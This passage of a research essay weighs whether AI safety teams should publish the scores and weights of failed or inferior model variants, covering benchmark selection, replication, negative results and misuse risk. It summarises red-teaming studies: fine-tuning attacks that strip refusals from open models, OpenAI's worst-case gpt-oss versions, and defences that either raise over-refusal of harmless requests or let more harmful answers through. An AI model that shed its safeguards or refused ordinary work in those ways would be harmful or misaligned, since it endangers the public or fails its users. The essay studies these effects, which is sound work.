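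LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation didn't separate finding a variant that really is better, which is a good reason to test many, from finding one that was lucky. When LMArena simulated identical models, whose scores could differ only by luck, the benefit was around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The figures of 50 and 100 points therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of luck alone.

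LMArena also argued that the luck soon disappears, because new votes keep arriving after release. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the site would mark the winner's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Safety papers have no such correction, because a team typically scores its variants once, on a fixed set of prompts, and publishes the winner's lucky score unchanged.

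Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish the score of every variant permanently and to limit how many a company could test at once, for example to three. The site's policy was to publish results only for models that the public can use. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed with its first reply, because he thought people could use the hidden scores to judge how well companies were doing at building useful models. None of them was asking Meta to release the weights of its other 26 variants. Publishing scores is also enough to deal with selection among safety variants.

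### Testing again with measures nobody had

The case for releasing weights is strongest when a useful test appears after publication. Stored answers help if the new test is only a new way of judging them, such as a better harmfulness judge or a check for nonsense, but researchers need the models themselves to run a new attack.

Maini and colleagues released models trained on data from which they had filtered toxic and other harmful text, along with unfiltered models for comparison. When O'Brien's team attacked both kinds by further training, the filtered models did not consistently resist the attacks better than the unfiltered ones. This was puzzling because filtering had worked well against biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering can stop a model from learning precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not from picking up general tendencies such as toxicity.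 This hypothesis is still unconfirmed, but they would have had much less reason to propose it if Maini's team had released only its recommended models. Rosati's later finding that the ranking of two Deep Ignorance models can reverse also depended on having access to both.

Readers can also use the weights to settle simpler questions. O'Brien and colleagues report that the fully trained unfiltered model scored 47.08% on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, in one table and 51.87% in another. This 4.79-point difference is larger than the 4.56-point gap on LAMBADA that put the strong-filter model behind another model on general ability. Anyone with the weights can run the test and see which figure they get.

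Such checks can take little computing time. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) is an audit of 263 released models that other researchers had trained to forget some of their data. Repeating the full measurement on one model took less than 40 minutes of processor time. Because the models were public, others could check the result without relying on the auditors' code.

It is harder to tell how many people use inferior variants. The collection page for the models by O'Brien and colleagues has shown 407 downloads for the unfiltered baseline and 161 for the strong-filter model, but these counts are only crude evidence that people want the baseline. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site normally counts every request for a small configuration file, including requests that only check whether the file exists. It also doesn't remove repeat downloads by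 the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, so one researcher whose program reloads the model every night could account for 30 downloads in a month.

The collection also contains an untrained model with random weights, which had 67 downloads. Ten of the 18 trained models had between 65 and 82. This suggests that automated traffic produces around 70 downloads for any model in the collection. Subtracting that would leave about 340 for the baseline and 90 for the strong-filter model. The baseline probably attracts more interest, but the counts don't show whether people wanted it for a fair comparison, for a new project or for the biological knowledge that the filter removes from the others. Publishers can pay Hugging Face for anonymised logs that separate the types of request and identify repeat users by a code, but these logs don't record what anyone did with the model.

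### What replication studies found

Researchers disagree about how much published material others need to confirm a result. Gundersen's team tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. It gave up on eight because it couldn't get the data or hardware. Of the remaining papers, it at least partly reproduced 86% of those that shared code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data. Poor documentation of shared code caused surprisingly few problems, but poor documentation of data was a serious obstacle.

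These percentages are uncertain because they come from small samples, six papers out of seven and five out of 15 (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*). Their 95% Wilson intervals, 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, overlap. The sampled papers are also older than today's language models, and the study did not test whether releasing weights helps.

Other studies show that replication often depends on knowledge the authors never wrote down. Raff (2019) tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using their code and succeeded with 63.5%. Gundersen and colleagues report that the figure rose to 84% after Raff contacted the authors. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to make research easier to verify, cites an AI system that writes code from a paper's text alone and replicates roughly 45% of the results on a public benchmark.

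Conferences have tried to improve reproducibility with checklists on which authors report whether they have described their experiments and shared their materials. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. Coakley's team used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from these four conferences and ICLR. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but the rise began before the checklists. At NeurIPS, the share with open code grew by about five percentage points a year both before and after 2019.

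Checklists may still have changed some habits. The share of NeurIPS papers that described their hardware grew by less than one percentage point a year before the checklist and by nearly 12 a year after it. Descriptions of the experimental setup, including the settings used, were getting slightly rarer at NeurIPS before the checklist and became more common after it, though the opposite happened at AAAI. Coakley's team scored each paper on seven items, none of which covers the release of weights or the number of variants trained, so a paper could get full marks while reporting only the best of ten versions.

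Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) go further in *Reproducibility*. They want AI researchers to preregister their work, which means publishing their predictions and planned experiments before running them. A safety team that did this would state its tests and its rule for choosing a winner in advance, so readers would know if it changed either after seeing the scores.

### Whether retraining from code is enough

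Opponents of releasing the weights of inferior variants can point out that anyone who needs one can train it from the published code. This is often a good argument when the variants are adapters, because a well-equipped laboratory could rebuild one of HARC's ablation versions fairly cheaply.

The argument is much weaker for models trained from scratch. Each Deep Ignorance model took about 15,632 hours of processor time, or five days on 128 processors, and a computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the training from scratch. O'Brien's team attacked a finished model with further training in about 17 hours on two processors. Few people would try a new attack of that size on the unfiltered baseline if they had to rebuild the model first, because rebuilding it would take roughly 460 times as much processor time as the attack.

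Published code doesn't always work, either. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 problems that users reported when they tried to reproduce machine learning papers. The problems come from 1,149 papers, or 9% of the 12,686 from which they were selected. The true share of papers with problems could be much higher, because many papers may have had no users who tried to reproduce them. *ReproBridge* (2026) turns papers and their code into packages that are easier to rerun, based on the observation that both often leave out necessary details. AI agents can increasingly fill in such details, which saves labour but doesn't reduce the cost of the training itself.

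Even a successful rebuild is a different model, because the random seed, hardware and software may all differ. Coakley and colleagues note that hardware and software differences can change results enough to alter a conclusion when the margins are small. Suppose a team reports that a failed defence stopped 40% of attacks, and somebody retrains it and finds 50%. The original measurement may have been wrong, or the new copy may be better. A reader with the original weights can find out by repeating the measurement on the same model.

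Retraining is the better test of whether a method works in general. If five laboratories train the same defence and it fails every time, that is far stronger evidence against the method than five tests of one set of weights. When an adapter is cheap to train, a team that wants to support a claim about its method should therefore publish the code and the scores from several training runs first. Releasing the weights adds most when the model was expensive to train, when the claim depends on a small difference, or when other researchers want to study what happens inside the model.

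## Failed methods and the publishing of negative results

Some inferior variants are weaker versions of an idea that worked, but others come from ideas that did not work at all. A finding that a method failed, or did no better than the alternative, is a negative result. Researchers publish fewer negative results than they obtain, a tendency known as publication bias. The unpublished studies are often called the file drawer, a term the psychologist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1979.

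If a team tries a defence, sees it fail and doesn't publish the result, the next team may waste time on the same attempt. AI systems that do research may waste work in the same way. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out that such systems learn from the published record, so they learn little about what doesn't work if that record contains few failed experiments. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a chemistry study in which adding failed reactions to the training data improved a language model's predictions. Lee admits that the wider argument is still untested.

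In safety research, unpublished failures can also lead people to trust defences that don't work. Suppose ten teams try the same useless defence, and each has a 5% chance of a lucky result that looks like success. There is about a 40% chance that at least one team gets lucky. If one does and only that team publishes, readers see its success and none of the nine failures. A useless method for making models faster would only disappoint the people who tried it, but people who rely on a useless defence may find out that it doesn't work only after the model has helped with something harmful.

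Failures also matter more for safety claims than for most other claims, because safety claims are about what a model will not do. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases in which the model failed. A team that reports only its successful tests leaves out the evidence readers most need.

### How many failures go unpublished

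Researchers in other fields have measured publication bias, and Lee collects several figures. Fanelli examined over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007. The share reporting positive results was above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. These high rates don't prove bias, because researchers might be good at choosing hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues made a more telling comparison in psychology, where some journals offer Registered Reports, a format in which they promise to publish a study whatever it finds. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

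Many unpublished results never reach a reviewer. Franco and colleagues followed experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that researchers had not written up about two-thirds of the null results (those showing no effect). Changing what journals accept would therefore help only if researchers came to expect journals to accept null results.

Attempts to repeat published work give indirect evidence of publication bias. According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, a project that repeated 100 psychology studies found a significant effect in the same direction in only 36% of them, and the effects were about half as large as the original ones. A similar project in cancer biology planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50, with effects 85% smaller on average. Publication bias would produce this pattern, because effects are overstated in the literature when larger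 ones are more likely to be published, but weak methods would produce it too.

Lee reports that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. About 76 claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and about 60 of those used a weak baseline for the comparison. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning does worse.

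The closest measurement for AI safety is a pilot study by Navaie, which checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Navaie wants the field to adopt a code of conduct that includes reporting failures.

| Practice | Share of the ten papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reporting | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0% | 0.0% to 27.8% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
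| Worst-case or adversarial testing | 40% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 90% | 59.6% to 98.2% |

These figures are preliminary because Navaie judged all the papers alone, and a second reader might have disagreed. A larger study with a second reader is under way. The verification figure is also less damning than it looks, because it counts only replications, audits and outside tests that the paper itself cites, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results. The figure for complete reporting is more relevant here. If the ten papers are typical, most alignment papers leave something out, even at the upper limit of 40.4%.

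### Three kinds of negative result

Researchers use the term "negative result" for three situations. If a method fails a fair test, that is evidence against the method. If a team gives up before tuning a method properly, it has evidence only against the settings it tried. If a defence passes its first tests but fails a stronger one, the first tests were too easy. Lee sorts failures similarly, into flawed experiments, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. Many abandoned safety variants probably belong with the unclear cases, because the team moved on before finding out what went wrong.

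A team should report how much it tuned a failed method, even if it made only one attempt, to show that the test was fair. Other researchers can then skip the settings it tried without dismissing the method.

The test must also have enough statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real benefit. Suppose, out of every 100 harmful requests, a model with the defence refuses 10 that the untreated model would answer but answers 4 that the untreated model would refuse. The defence then has a net benefit of six percentage points. A test with 100 prompts would detect this benefit only about a third of the time, while a test with about 300 prompts would detect it 80% of the time.

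A team can tell readers in advance what its test could miss. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, compared two versions of a cyber-defence game with 40 players each. They calculated that the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.63 standard deviations, which is fairly large. They later found no reliable difference, but this doesn't rule out a small one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) went further by setting a minimum level of statistical power. An effect the researchers had predicted did not appear in 12 language models. It was still absent after they added three more, which brought the study above the minimum and made the failure more informative.

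A method can also appear to fail because it never took effect. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) found no benefit from giving software background information to help it transcribe interviews. The researchers then checked that the change they were testing had taken place. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a similar check failed. A safety instruction meant to increase protective language did not reliably do so in either of the two models, and in one case such language fell to 0.74 times its usual level. The researchers reported this as a finding and acknowledged that it left the cause of their other results unclear. A team with a failed defence could likewise check that the adapter loaded and changed the model's answers.

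Finally, a negative result is more useful with a tested or testable explanation of the failure. When a defence fails a stronger test, the team should first show that its copy of the defence passes the original test, since the failure may otherwise be due to a fault in the copy.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular research tool, had performed worse than linear probes, a much simpler one. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could understand. A linear probe uses labelled examples to learn a single weighted sum of the internal activity.

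The team used both tools to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. It had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 of unfamiliar kinds, some with jailbreaks that the training prompts did not include. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe would rank the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

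Smith and colleagues then checked whether the comparison had been unfair. Their autoencoders had not been trained on real chat conversations, so the researchers trained new ones on chats and adapted the old ones. Adapting the old ones closed only about half the gap. The researchers also gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the activity itself. On unfamiliar prompts, this lowered the probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and 0.039 with an adapted one. The autoencoders had evidently lost some of the information the task required.

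The failure is still not fully explained. Harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, or the autoencoders may have failed to learn the right ones, and the team suspects a mixture of causes. The task also left little room for improvement, because the probe was already nearly perfect. The autoencoders had still been useful for improving the probe, because they revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. This clue had nothing to do with harm, and the team removed such clues before the final comparison.

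The team wrote that this result alone would not have changed its plans, but others had found similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders looked promising for several jobs, such as detecting poor-quality data, until simple methods did about as well. Their blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes early successes that repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They had also noticed surprisingly few negative results about autoencoders in earlier work. Partly because of these published failures, Google DeepMind's team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

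### False biology texts in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues published a failed method alongside their successful filtering method. They expected teaching a filtered model false biology to protect it better than filtering alone, and an earlier demonstration by Anthropic's alignment team had succeeded. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other distorted the text heavily and repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. The team then mixed these texts into the second stage of training.

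The false texts slightly slowed the models' learning of the unwanted subject during further training, but only on multiple-choice questions. In the other attacks they gave no benefit over filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat tests. The team also tried a version of the idea on two smaller models from Maini's group, using compliant but incompetent answers to harmful requests. This was largely ineffective too, although circuit breaking worked on the same models.

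The team offers two explanations. The first is that the false texts may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on multiple-choice tests. This is plausible because three models had all answered 405 of the original test's 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone. The team had removed those questions, but subtler clues may remain. The second is that Claude rewrote each document separately, so the errors may not have taught the models a consistent false belief.

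This result is good evidence against two ways of writing false texts but only weak evidence against the general idea. A team that planned a consistent set of falsehoods might still succeed, and it could start from the prompts and the two models trained on false texts that O'Brien's team released. Another team could test the first explanation by reading those models' answers to open questions. The write-up takes up only two paragraphs in the main text and a brief appendix.

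### Nine defences for reasoning models

Later testing has overturned many published defences. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined nine for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Three insert safety reminders or checks while the model is thinking, and the other six train the model further. The researchers applied each defence to four open models and tested them on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They chose difficult harmful prompts because the standard ones no longer showed differences between the models. Four guard models judged whether each answer was a refusal.

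The table shows the results for four of the defences on two of the models. Lower is better in every column.

| Version | Qwen3-8B: harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
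| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |

None of the 36 combinations of defence and model reduced both over-refusal and harmful answers. Over-refusal rose in 32 of them, and in the other four the model answered more harmful requests. Most of the defences reduced one problem but worsened the other, and some worsened both. RAPO did so for GPT-OSS-20B, and R1-ACT, another training method, did so for three of the four models.

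A defence can still be useful after a result like this. ThinkSafe greatly reduced harmful answers on Qwen3-8B, and someone who fears misuse more than needless refusals might still choose it. Some of the methods may also have needed more tuning for these models. Ri and colleagues published their code but withheld all the trained models as a precaution against misuse.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found a similar problem in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The test set had 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical documents. Untreated models detected 82.7% of the attacks, but models trained to resist attacks let 62% to 73% through. The training also made them worse at their work, and one completed only 1% of its tasks.

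Results like these are a reason to keep defended models, including those that look successful, available for later tests. To repeat Ri's comparison with a new test, researchers would first have to rebuild 24 trained models.

### What conferences and journals ask for

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested giving authors extra pages for negative results. It also raised the possibility of requiring authors to include every failure that led to a published success, and of indexing these failures so search engines could find them.

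NeurIPS (2026) now lets authors submit a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, but its reviewing guidelines require more than a failed experiment. The result must be surprising and supported by deeper analysis, and it should change how researchers approach an important question, though authors need not offer a remedy. The autoencoder findings could probably have met this standard, but an over-refusing adapter would not, because it is unsurprising that training a model to refuse makes it refuse too much.

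Smaller events are more open to negative results. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mention a NeurIPS workshop with a challenge to debunk common beliefs about deep learning, and a reproducibility challenge that has run since 2018. They note that such initiatives attract few submissions compared with the main conferences.

Another route is a journal such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, but does not require novelty. Papers published there can still reach the conference audience. Of the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS chose to feature in 2026, 64 came from that journal.

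Some conferences also run artifact evaluation, in which reviewers examine a paper's code, data or other material. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, awards separate badges for material that is available, material that works and results that another team has confirmed. But reviewers look only at what the authors submit, so a team can earn these badges without disclosing its failed versions.

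NeurIPS requires a checklist with every paper, and Aref and colleagues reprint the current questions with their answers. One question is whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Authors may answer no, and reviewers can't reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to the contribution. If the code covers only some of the experiments, the authors should state which ones they left out and why.

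Another question asks whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The guidance's examples are usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. It acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and that many papers don't need them, but asks authors to make an honest effort. A team that releases a poorly protected variant would have to consider this question for both that variant and its recommended model.

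The question on computing resources comes closest to asking about failed variants. It tells authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on omitted failed attempts. This would show that some experiments were omitted, but not what they were or how they scored. Authors can also answer no to this question, as Aref's team did.

### The case against publishing more failures

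Writing up a failure takes time that a team could spend on a method that works. Lee, who wants far more failures in print, concedes that the proposal doesn't address the extra labour or the risk of helping competitors. Most of the labour is in diagnosing the failure, and a team can reduce the work by publishing less formally. Smith's team released its autoencoder results as a set of notes because it didn't think they suited a paper. If a team has already tested a failed variant, adding the variant's scores to a table takes a few minutes.

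Reviewers have even less time to spare. Lee reports that submissions to the ICLR conference rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. Pangram Labs, which makes software that detects AI-written text, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-generated. A separate paper for every failed variant would add to reviewers' workload. An appendix would add much less, and readers who don't need it can skip it.

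The most serious objection is that weak negative results can mislead people. Lee warns that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than silence. In the earlier example of a defence with a real benefit of six points, about two-thirds of tests with 100 prompts would miss that benefit. If ten teams each ran such a test and reported every miss as a failure of the defence, most of the published evidence would count against a defence that works.

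Teams can solve this by publishing their measurements as well as their conclusions. If the ten teams tested the same version on different prompts and released the outcome for each prompt, anyone could combine their tests into one with 1,000 prompts, which would almost certainly detect the benefit. For most failed variants, a team therefore needs to publish only the scores with their intervals, the outcome for each prompt and the settings it tried. A full diagnosis is worth the time when other people already rely on the method or are likely to try it.

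## Estimating the risk of misuse

Publishing a table of scores for a failed defence helps an attacker little, but publishing the weights gives everyone a working model, including people who want help with a crime. How much this matters depends on what those people could already get. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow.

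Kapoor's team recommends six steps for estimating the risk of misuse. The analyst names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, describes the risk without the model, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. The team checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six studies could still be right about the danger, but they don't show that open models increased it.

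For a safety variant, most of the fourth step is a subtraction. For one kind of misuse and one kind of user, let V be the best performance that user could get from the variant, given their skill, money and time. Let P be the best performance the same user could get from everything already public. The variant adds max(0, V − P) to the user's best performance. If P is at least as high as V, the variant adds nothing, however badly protected it is. Estimating expected harm would also require knowing how many such users there are, how likely they are to act and how much damage they would do. Nobody has good figures for these, so most teams will have to rely on the subtraction.

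### What the estimate depends on

V depends more on the base model's capability than on how the variant behaves when published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging open weights by what a well-resourced user could extract from them with further training. By this standard, a variant that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing can be equally dangerous if they share a base model. The paper also cites evidence that removing safeguards affects dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

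Small models can still be harmful for some purposes, though. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable added risk from open image models that people use to make sexual images of others without consent, and many of those models run on a laptop or phone. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for it, but that assessment would need redoing for current models.

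P is at least as high as the performance of the untreated base model, if that model is public. P may be higher, because people often publish altered versions of popular models. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many open models have had their safeguards disabled or been trained for harmful tasks.

The cost of reproducing the variant matters most when nothing similar is public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a piece of research but could not have produced it. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford the training. Few people lack the money to train an adapter on one processor, but many couldn't afford to train a model from scratch, such as those in Deep Ignorance. Misusers also share their work. Tse and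 colleagues point out that a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download.

Finally, the estimate has to cover the years after publication. Developers and hosting sites can stop new downloads but, as Kapoor and colleagues note, they can't revoke existing copies, which users can keep passing on. V may rise as people find better ways to train the model further. P also rises as others release stronger models, so the marginal risk of an old research model will usually shrink. But because a team can delay publication and can't undo it, a very uncertain estimate is a reason to wait or to start with a limited release.

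### Adapters on public models

An over-refusing adapter on Llama adds almost no direct capability, because anyone who doesn't want the refusals can use Llama without it. The same is true of most weaker settings, such as autoRiver's ten HARC adapters. But publishing a safety change can help people undo it, so the risk isn't exactly zero.

Some failed defences make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. STAR-1, one of the nine defences described earlier, had this effect on GPT-OSS-20B. If such a variant were published, people who wanted to misuse the model would not have to remove its refusals themselves. This would help them only a little if others had already posted versions without refusals, but more if the model were new or little known. ThinkSafe's policy of not releasing any model that is more harmful than its base model is therefore a sensible rule for adapters.

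Models made faulty on purpose carry a different risk, because someone could rename one and pass it off as sound. The 56 AuditBench models are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which is public, so a determined person could make a similar model. Publication saves that person the work of implanting the fault and training the model not to disclose it. But it also lets a hosting site compare a suspicious upload with the original, which it couldn't do with a model made in secret. The comparison can fail because further training changes the weights, and Tse and colleagues note that identifying marks are hard to preserve in open models.

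### The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model

An untreated baseline trained from scratch can be the most dangerous variant in a project. Once released, it may be the only public model of its kind that still has the knowledge the method removes, and few outsiders could afford to train a copy.

The short risk statement in O'Brien and colleagues' paper covers all their released models together and doesn't single out the unfiltered one. They expected the work to have mainly positive effects because it dealt only with proxy knowledge of biological threats, used existing datasets and tests or material derived from them, and introduced no new attacks. The released models were also weaker than comparable open models, which they gave as another reason. In a blog post, they added that they could be relatively open about their data and results because the knowledge they tested was not unsafe in itself.

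Their own measurements support the claim about weaker models. They tested six other open models of similar size on WMDP-Bio, the biology test, where a higher score means the model has more of the unwanted knowledge. The table shows three of the six.

| Model | All questions | Harder multiple-choice subset | Cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Deep Ignorance model | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
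| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

All six models scored higher than the unfiltered model on the full test. The only lower score in the comparison was Gemma-3 4B's on the cloze questions, where it trailed by about two questions out of 1,076. The unfiltered model is also awkward to use because, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, it doesn't follow instructions and often repeats itself. A misuser would do better with Llama, so publishing the unfiltered model probably added very little risk.

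This argument works because other organisations had already published more knowledgeable models, and because O'Brien's team stopped training once its model passed 50% on the test. A team whose unfiltered baseline was the best public model in its subject could not use it. Multiple-choice scores on proxy knowledge are also only indirect evidence of how much a model would help with a real weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues were more careful with data and withheld the text that their filters had removed. They suggest that high-quality data, more than computing power, may be the main obstacle for attackers, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests. If they are right, the removed text, already sorted, could have been more useful to an attacker than the unfiltered weights.

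### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

A team can try to measure V, instead of guessing it, by acting as an attacker. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the company released its open model gpt-oss (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could train gpt-oss further but not build a similar model from scratch. They then made one version that almost never refused and others with extra training in biology or cybersecurity.

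The worst-case version scored one point higher than o3, then a leading closed model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model, when that model could browse the web. The extra biology training helped partly because the model stopped refusing.

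Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss already answered every test request. All its versions scored below o3 on the hacking challenges. No model completed an attack on the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking challenges did not fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The company published gpt-oss, the test results and a general description of the extra training, but not the weights of the worst-case versions. The researchers acknowledged that even the description might help an attacker, but judged that the benefits of openness outweighed this concern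 at this level of detail.

The study underestimated P because the team did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. It may also have underestimated V, because its training data was limited and its tools were simple, and a determined attacker might have done better.

Few academic teams could afford a study like this. A team with an over-refusing adapter on a public model doesn't need one, because anyone can already use the base model without the adapter. The expense is easier to justify for a capable model whose base is not public.

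### When disclosure helps defenders

Publishing a variant can also help people prevent misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe weighed these two effects after the argument over GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back for several months in 2019. They argue that publication helps attackers if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway, can understand and apply it, and can use knowledge of a defence to get around it. It helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem, more people start working on a solution, and an effective solution exists that users can easily adopt.

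Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which was expensive and had to be done building by building. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are generally harder to change than software. They don't consider the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion alone doesn't show that research should be kept secret.

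Whether publishing a failed defence helps attackers or defenders more depends on who relies on it. If nobody does, publication mainly helps defenders, who can choose something else. Most abandoned variants are probably in this group. If a company uses a related defence on a model it hosts, it can change the defence or add filters for all its users at once. The researchers should warn the company first and publish after it has had time to respond.

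The hardest case is when a related defence is built into weights that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues note that an update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, and a misuser has no reason to. A good update may not exist anyway, because current safeguards typically fail against the many ways of altering an open model. Publishing details of the failure can therefore help attackers without giving defenders a way to fix the copies already in circulation.

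Even then, other developers need to know that the defence fails before they rely on it for a more capable model. The warning gives attackers less information if the defence failed a standard test, which anyone with the weights could have run, than if it failed under a new attack. In either case, researchers can publish the warning without the weights, so Ri's team made a reasonable compromise by withholding its trained versions of the nine defences.

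### Two variants compared

Circuit Breakers on Qwen-2.5-7B, an earlier example of a failed defence, is an adapter on a small public model. For comparison, Wallace's team used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which OpenAI did not release, in its biology tests to estimate what an attacker might achieve by getting round o3's safeguards. The table gives estimates of what publishing the weights of each would have added in August 2025.

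| Factor | Circuit Breakers on Qwen-2.5-7B | Helpful-only o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the untreated model public? | Yes | No |
| What would it take to reproduce? | Training one adapter | Training a frontier model |
| Best public substitute | Untreated Qwen or a stronger open model | DeepSeek R1, or gpt-oss with further training |
| Added biological capability | None | About 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 |
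| Added cybersecurity capability | None | Some, since o3 beat every version of gpt-oss |
| Control lost | None, as Qwen is already public | Monitoring, and the power to cut off abusers |

Estimating the risk for Qwen doesn't require new tests. The failed defence still made attacks on Qwen somewhat less successful, so an attacker would prefer the untreated model. Stronger open models were also available.

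The estimate of 3 to 5 points for o3 is rougher because it assumes that o3 led DeepSeek R1 by about as much as the worst-case gpt-oss did, since the two performed similarly. How much o3's weights would have helped also depends on the user. Once gpt-oss was public, an attacker with a million-dollar budget could have reached roughly o3's level in biology without them. Someone with less money would have gained a finished model, though running one that large takes expensive hardware. A few points on a test may also correspond to a large or a negligible change in real danger.

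OpenAI's loss of control might have mattered more than the points. People could already try to trick the hosted o3 into helping them, but OpenAI could watch for abuse and close accounts, which it could not do with downloaded weights.

These estimates also go out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap held, most of what o3's weights would have added in August 2025 was available elsewhere a year later. The newest closed models would still have a lead, so a team needs to repeat the comparison shortly before it publishes.

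### How the dispute over open weights affects the estimate

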